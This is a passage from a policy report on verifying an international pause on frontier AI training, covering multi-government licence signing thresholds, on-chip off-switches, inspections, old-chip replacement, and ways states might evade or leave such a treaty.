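| Encrypting models so that they run only on approved chips | 1–5 years | The original developer can still misuse its own model |
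| Sealed limits on computation | Several years | Splitting one run into many |

The proposal is least definite about who would be in charge. It would let either a national regulator or a treaty body issue the licences. An international organisation would keep the registry, but it might have no formal authority over states and only issue warnings for national regulators to act on. A government that wanted to keep training AI models could then ignore the warnings and have its own regulator renew the licences. A pause could bind governments only if no single government controlled the keys used to sign the licences.

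Existing treaties offer only partial precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member countries, and inspectors have verified the destruction of nearly all the stockpiles that members declared. Members can also request surprise inspections of one another. But the convention's inspectors cannot shut down a chemical plant remotely, so the pause button would require governments to give up more control.

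### Who could stop the chips

Suppose n governments each hold a key, and a licence is valid only if k of them sign it. If r governments refuse, n − r are left to sign, and the chips stop once that number falls below k. The smallest group that can stop them by refusing is therefore

n − k + 1

Suppose the United States, China, the European Union, India and Japan hold one key each. If three of the five must sign for the chips to run, any three can stop them by refusing, and if four must sign, any two can.

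Requiring more signatures makes it easier to stop the chips, for good reasons or bad. To illustrate, assume that each government has a 10% chance in any year of wanting to stop the chips for its own advantage, and a 50% chance of refusing to renew licences in a real emergency. If they all decide independently, the results are:

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Chance of a wrongful stop each year | Chance of a stop in a real emergency |
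|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 50% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 8% | 81% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 41% | 97% |

With three of five, the chips would keep running through half of all emergencies. With five of five, somebody would probably shut them down wrongfully within two years. Four of five is a compromise, but it would still lead to a wrongful shutdown about every twelve years, which might be too often for an economy that depends on AI.

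In practice allies would vote together. Under a three-of-five rule, a bloc of three governments would have complete control, because it could renew its own licences and refuse everyone else's. Under a four-of-five rule, the bloc could still block the other two governments' licences, but it would need one of them to help renew its own. Each side could then retaliate against the other, and Harack and colleagues compare this mutual vulnerability to nuclear deterrence. They also mention a very hypothetical option in which licences set how fast a chip may run, so that governments could retaliate in small steps instead of shutting each other down.

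The number of signatures required also affects how vulnerable the system is to theft and sabotage. If four of five are required, a thief needs four keys, but a saboteur can stop every chip by destroying two keys and their backups. A government that doesn't reply has the same effect as one that refuses. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question and knows of no prototype for shared control of training runs.

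With an emergency order to stop, a government that refuses to sign helps keep the chips running. If four of five governments must sign, any two can block the order. Harack and colleagues warn that if small groups can block such a mechanism, governments may hardly ever use it, and they compare it to the UN Security Council, whose permanent members can each veto action. Letting one government issue the order alone would prevent such blocking, but it would give that government a weapon against the others.

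### What governments could verify

Harack and colleagues assess whether states could verify five kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge or chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Regulate data-centre computing | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to an AI emergency | No | Maybe |
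| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Existing hardware is enough for agreements on sharing and pooling. A planned pause would come under the regulation of data-centre computing, while a sudden pause would come under emergency response.

These ratings rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and its uses. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may also have to cover. If the real problem is easier, their methods should still work. But the five-year forecast also assumes that governments make a serious effort, which no device can ensure.

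They describe two ways to check a computation without revealing it. The first uses confidential-computing features in recent Nvidia chips, which can prove what code ran on what data. It could start soonest because the chips already exist, although a capable state might find flaws in them. The second is to install new devices, similar to the cable taps that Cankaya and colleagues later proposed, that record digital fingerprints of all traffic on a data centre's network.

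With either method, the inspected government later takes the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides have examined. Programs there check whether the data match the fingerprints and whether the computation followed the rules. Only the result leaves the building. Nobody has built such a centre, and Harack and colleagues say that some of its security problems have no publicly known robust solution.

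Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about devices outside the chip than about new circuits inside it. No one knows how to inspect all of an advanced chip's transistors without destroying it, or how to prove that two such chips are identical. A network device can use older, larger circuits that both governments can examine. Harack and colleagues think that with a focused effort, such devices might be designed, built and deployed in as little as several months. That seems optimistic for the world's data centres, and they acknowledge that the cost and difficulty at scale are unknown. Like the cable taps, the devices could expose a forbidden run but not stop it.

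### The treaty's most important parts are the least mature

Ansari's survey of twenty mechanisms, from April 2026, places them on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspection, power monitoring, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks in software |
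| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Computation meters on chips, proof of how a model was trained, FlexHEG records, embedded off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Shared cryptographic control of training runs |

Ansari then judged how well each mechanism suited national regulation, a deal between two states, a multilateral treaty and self-regulation by companies. National regulators can already do a lot using cloud companies' records and customer checks. The mechanisms a treaty needs most are mainly in the table's last two rows.

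Physical inspection is an important exception because it is essential to a treaty and available now. A treaty could therefore begin with inspectors and add chip-based controls as they became ready. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

Ansari would accept chips that a state could tamper with, as long as the tampering left evidence, but a treaty could rely on that evidence only if inspectors found it before the forbidden model was finished. If a government unlocked 10,000 H100s the day after an inspection and ran them at 40% of capacity, they would complete 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. Inspectors who came every three months would discover the tampering about two months too late.

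Contacting the chips more often would help. Harack and colleagues suggest asking each chip for a signed reply every few seconds, so that a chip taken to a laboratory would soon be missed. As with location checks, a missing reply would justify sending an inspector but would not prove cheating.

### Replacing the old chips

Ansari cites CNAS estimates that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. By these estimates, if work began in January 2027, enough chips would have the mechanisms between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

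It might then be too late to make every manufacturer adopt them. Governments can impose a feature on nearly all advanced chips only while a few companies make them. Ansari estimates that this leverage will have eroded by about 2036 on an optimistic view and by about 2032 on a pessimistic one, before even the fastest programme could finish.

Deployment takes years because old chips stay in use. Suppose that:

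- the world's installed AI computing power doubles every year
- every new chip has the off-switch, whoever makes it
- nobody scraps or modifies the old chips.

After three years of annual doubling, the total is eight times as large, and the old chips provide one-eighth of it. After four years, they provide one-sixteenth.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If computing power grows by 50% a year instead of doubling, old chips provide 30% of the total after three years. If computing power doubles every year but a fifth of the new computing power lacks the switch, chips without the switch also provide 30%. A pause could slow the replacement of old chips, because the pause-button proposal includes quotas on chip production. Scrapping old chips early would speed it up.

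The old chips' share of the total is also a poor measure of the danger from them. If the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s when the switch was introduced, all ten million would still be there three years later. Hiding 1% of them would provide enough for the 10²⁶-operation training run in the discussion of usage licences, which needs 100,000 H100s for 29 days. Barnett (2026) similarly argues in *The Closing Window* that a treaty can fail because of the absolute number of untracked chips, even if inspectors know where most chips are.

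Old chips would therefore need separate treatment. Owners could install licensing firmware on some of them, or governments could gather them in guarded data centres. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch their chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This needs no new technology, but it would end the useful work those chips were doing.

### Chips outside the agreement

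In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty that relies on inspectors from the start. They work with Barnett at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting the development of AI much smarter than people. The United States and China would lead the treaty through an executive council. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². Any group of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, would have to be in a monitored building.

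Sixteen H100s at 40% of capacity would take five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A secret site with 1,000 could do it in 29 days. Its chips would draw about 0.7 megawatts, less than a hundredth of the threshold in the Texas power law, so electricity records alone might not reveal it. Scher and colleagues would combine those records with sales records, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Barnett warns that governments expecting a treaty might stockpile chips beforehand, so these methods work best if they start early.

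Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, because few factories can make them. The pause-button proposal would also track the equipment and materials those factories need, including EUV machines and the tools for packaging fast memory. This tracking would become less effective if more countries learned to make advanced chips. Ansari found that assessments of Chinese chipmaking vary, from placing it generations behind in some areas to placing it near parity with recent Western designs.

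Pressuring China could also backfire. Ansari cites a game-theory model in which very strict export controls lead the rival to develop its own chips faster, and distrust of foreign off-switches gives China another reason to do so. A treaty that covered Chinese chip factories with China's consent would be more durable than one that depended on keeping those factories technologically behind.

#### More efficient algorithms

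Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After three years at the slow rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 3.7 × 10²², and the permitted group of 16 H100s could train it in 67 days. After one year at the fast rate, the same chips could train it in 30 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such progress could weaken their proposed treaty, which they thought would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025.

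Governments could keep lowering the limits, but this would bring ever smaller groups of chips under inspection. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban, and leaves the exact prohibitions to them. Inspectors might interview researchers regularly. Barnett notes that few people can advance the most capable models, so a secret project might struggle to recruit them unnoticed.

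That advantage disappears if AI systems can do the research. Barnett's plan lets people keep running existing models because he assumes none is catastrophically dangerous, a category that includes models that could substantially help build dangerous ones. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so this assumption may not last. Once such a model existed, monitoring would have to cover every site with the few chips needed to run it. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because its owner could not prove to other governments that no copy remained.

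#### Training spread over many sites

Developers could also combine sites that are each small enough to avoid monitoring. Five groups of 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in a year if splitting the work lost no efficiency. The 80 chips would cost about $2.5 million at the price Scher and colleagues give. In practice, some efficiency would be lost and developers would need more chips, but some training methods need little communication between sites. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained on scattered machines that exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

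Barnett would limit the total memory of an unmonitored group of chips, which restricts the size of the model it can train. If that failed, governments could lower the 16-chip limit, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic or have intelligence agencies search for the sites. Lowering the limit would subject universities and small companies to more inspections. Watching traffic would increase surveillance of everyone, and Barnett admits that a competent adversary might still escape notice.

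#### Military secrets

Governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres, or even to reveal where the centres are. Harack and colleagues suggest putting the chips in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container and seal it, and its owner could then take it anywhere. Devices inside would use a network that hid the container's location to keep sending evidence that nobody had opened it and that the chips were following the rules.

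But the sensors might reveal a container's location. A rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and work out the distance from when the container's sensors registered it. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder. If parts broke, the owner would have to leave them in place or bring the container back for another inspection. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative. The scheme would also cover only the containers a government declared.

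#### Leaving the agreement

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. A government could likewise leave an AI treaty and take back the chips on its territory. If it ran its own licensing system under foreign observation, it could keep using every chip. If other states controlled the licences, the chips would stop working when their licences ran out, but those states would also have power over the government while it remained a member.

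Once a country openly withdraws from the pause, evidence of tampering is no longer useful, so the locks themselves have to resist tampering. Harack and colleagues expect that simple locks on a rack might be easy to bypass by rewiring the equipment, while locks inside the chips might be extremely difficult to defeat. Locks inside the chips would best survive a withdrawal, but they are also among the furthest from use. Until they exist, other countries would have to rely on sanctions or, as Scher and colleagues propose, disrupt the withdrawing country's project directly.

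Governments could also discourage members from leaving the pause by keeping some of their chips in neutral countries, where a departing member could not easily recover them. Harack and colleagues suggest moving chips there gradually and at the same pace, so that no government has to risk much before its rivals do.
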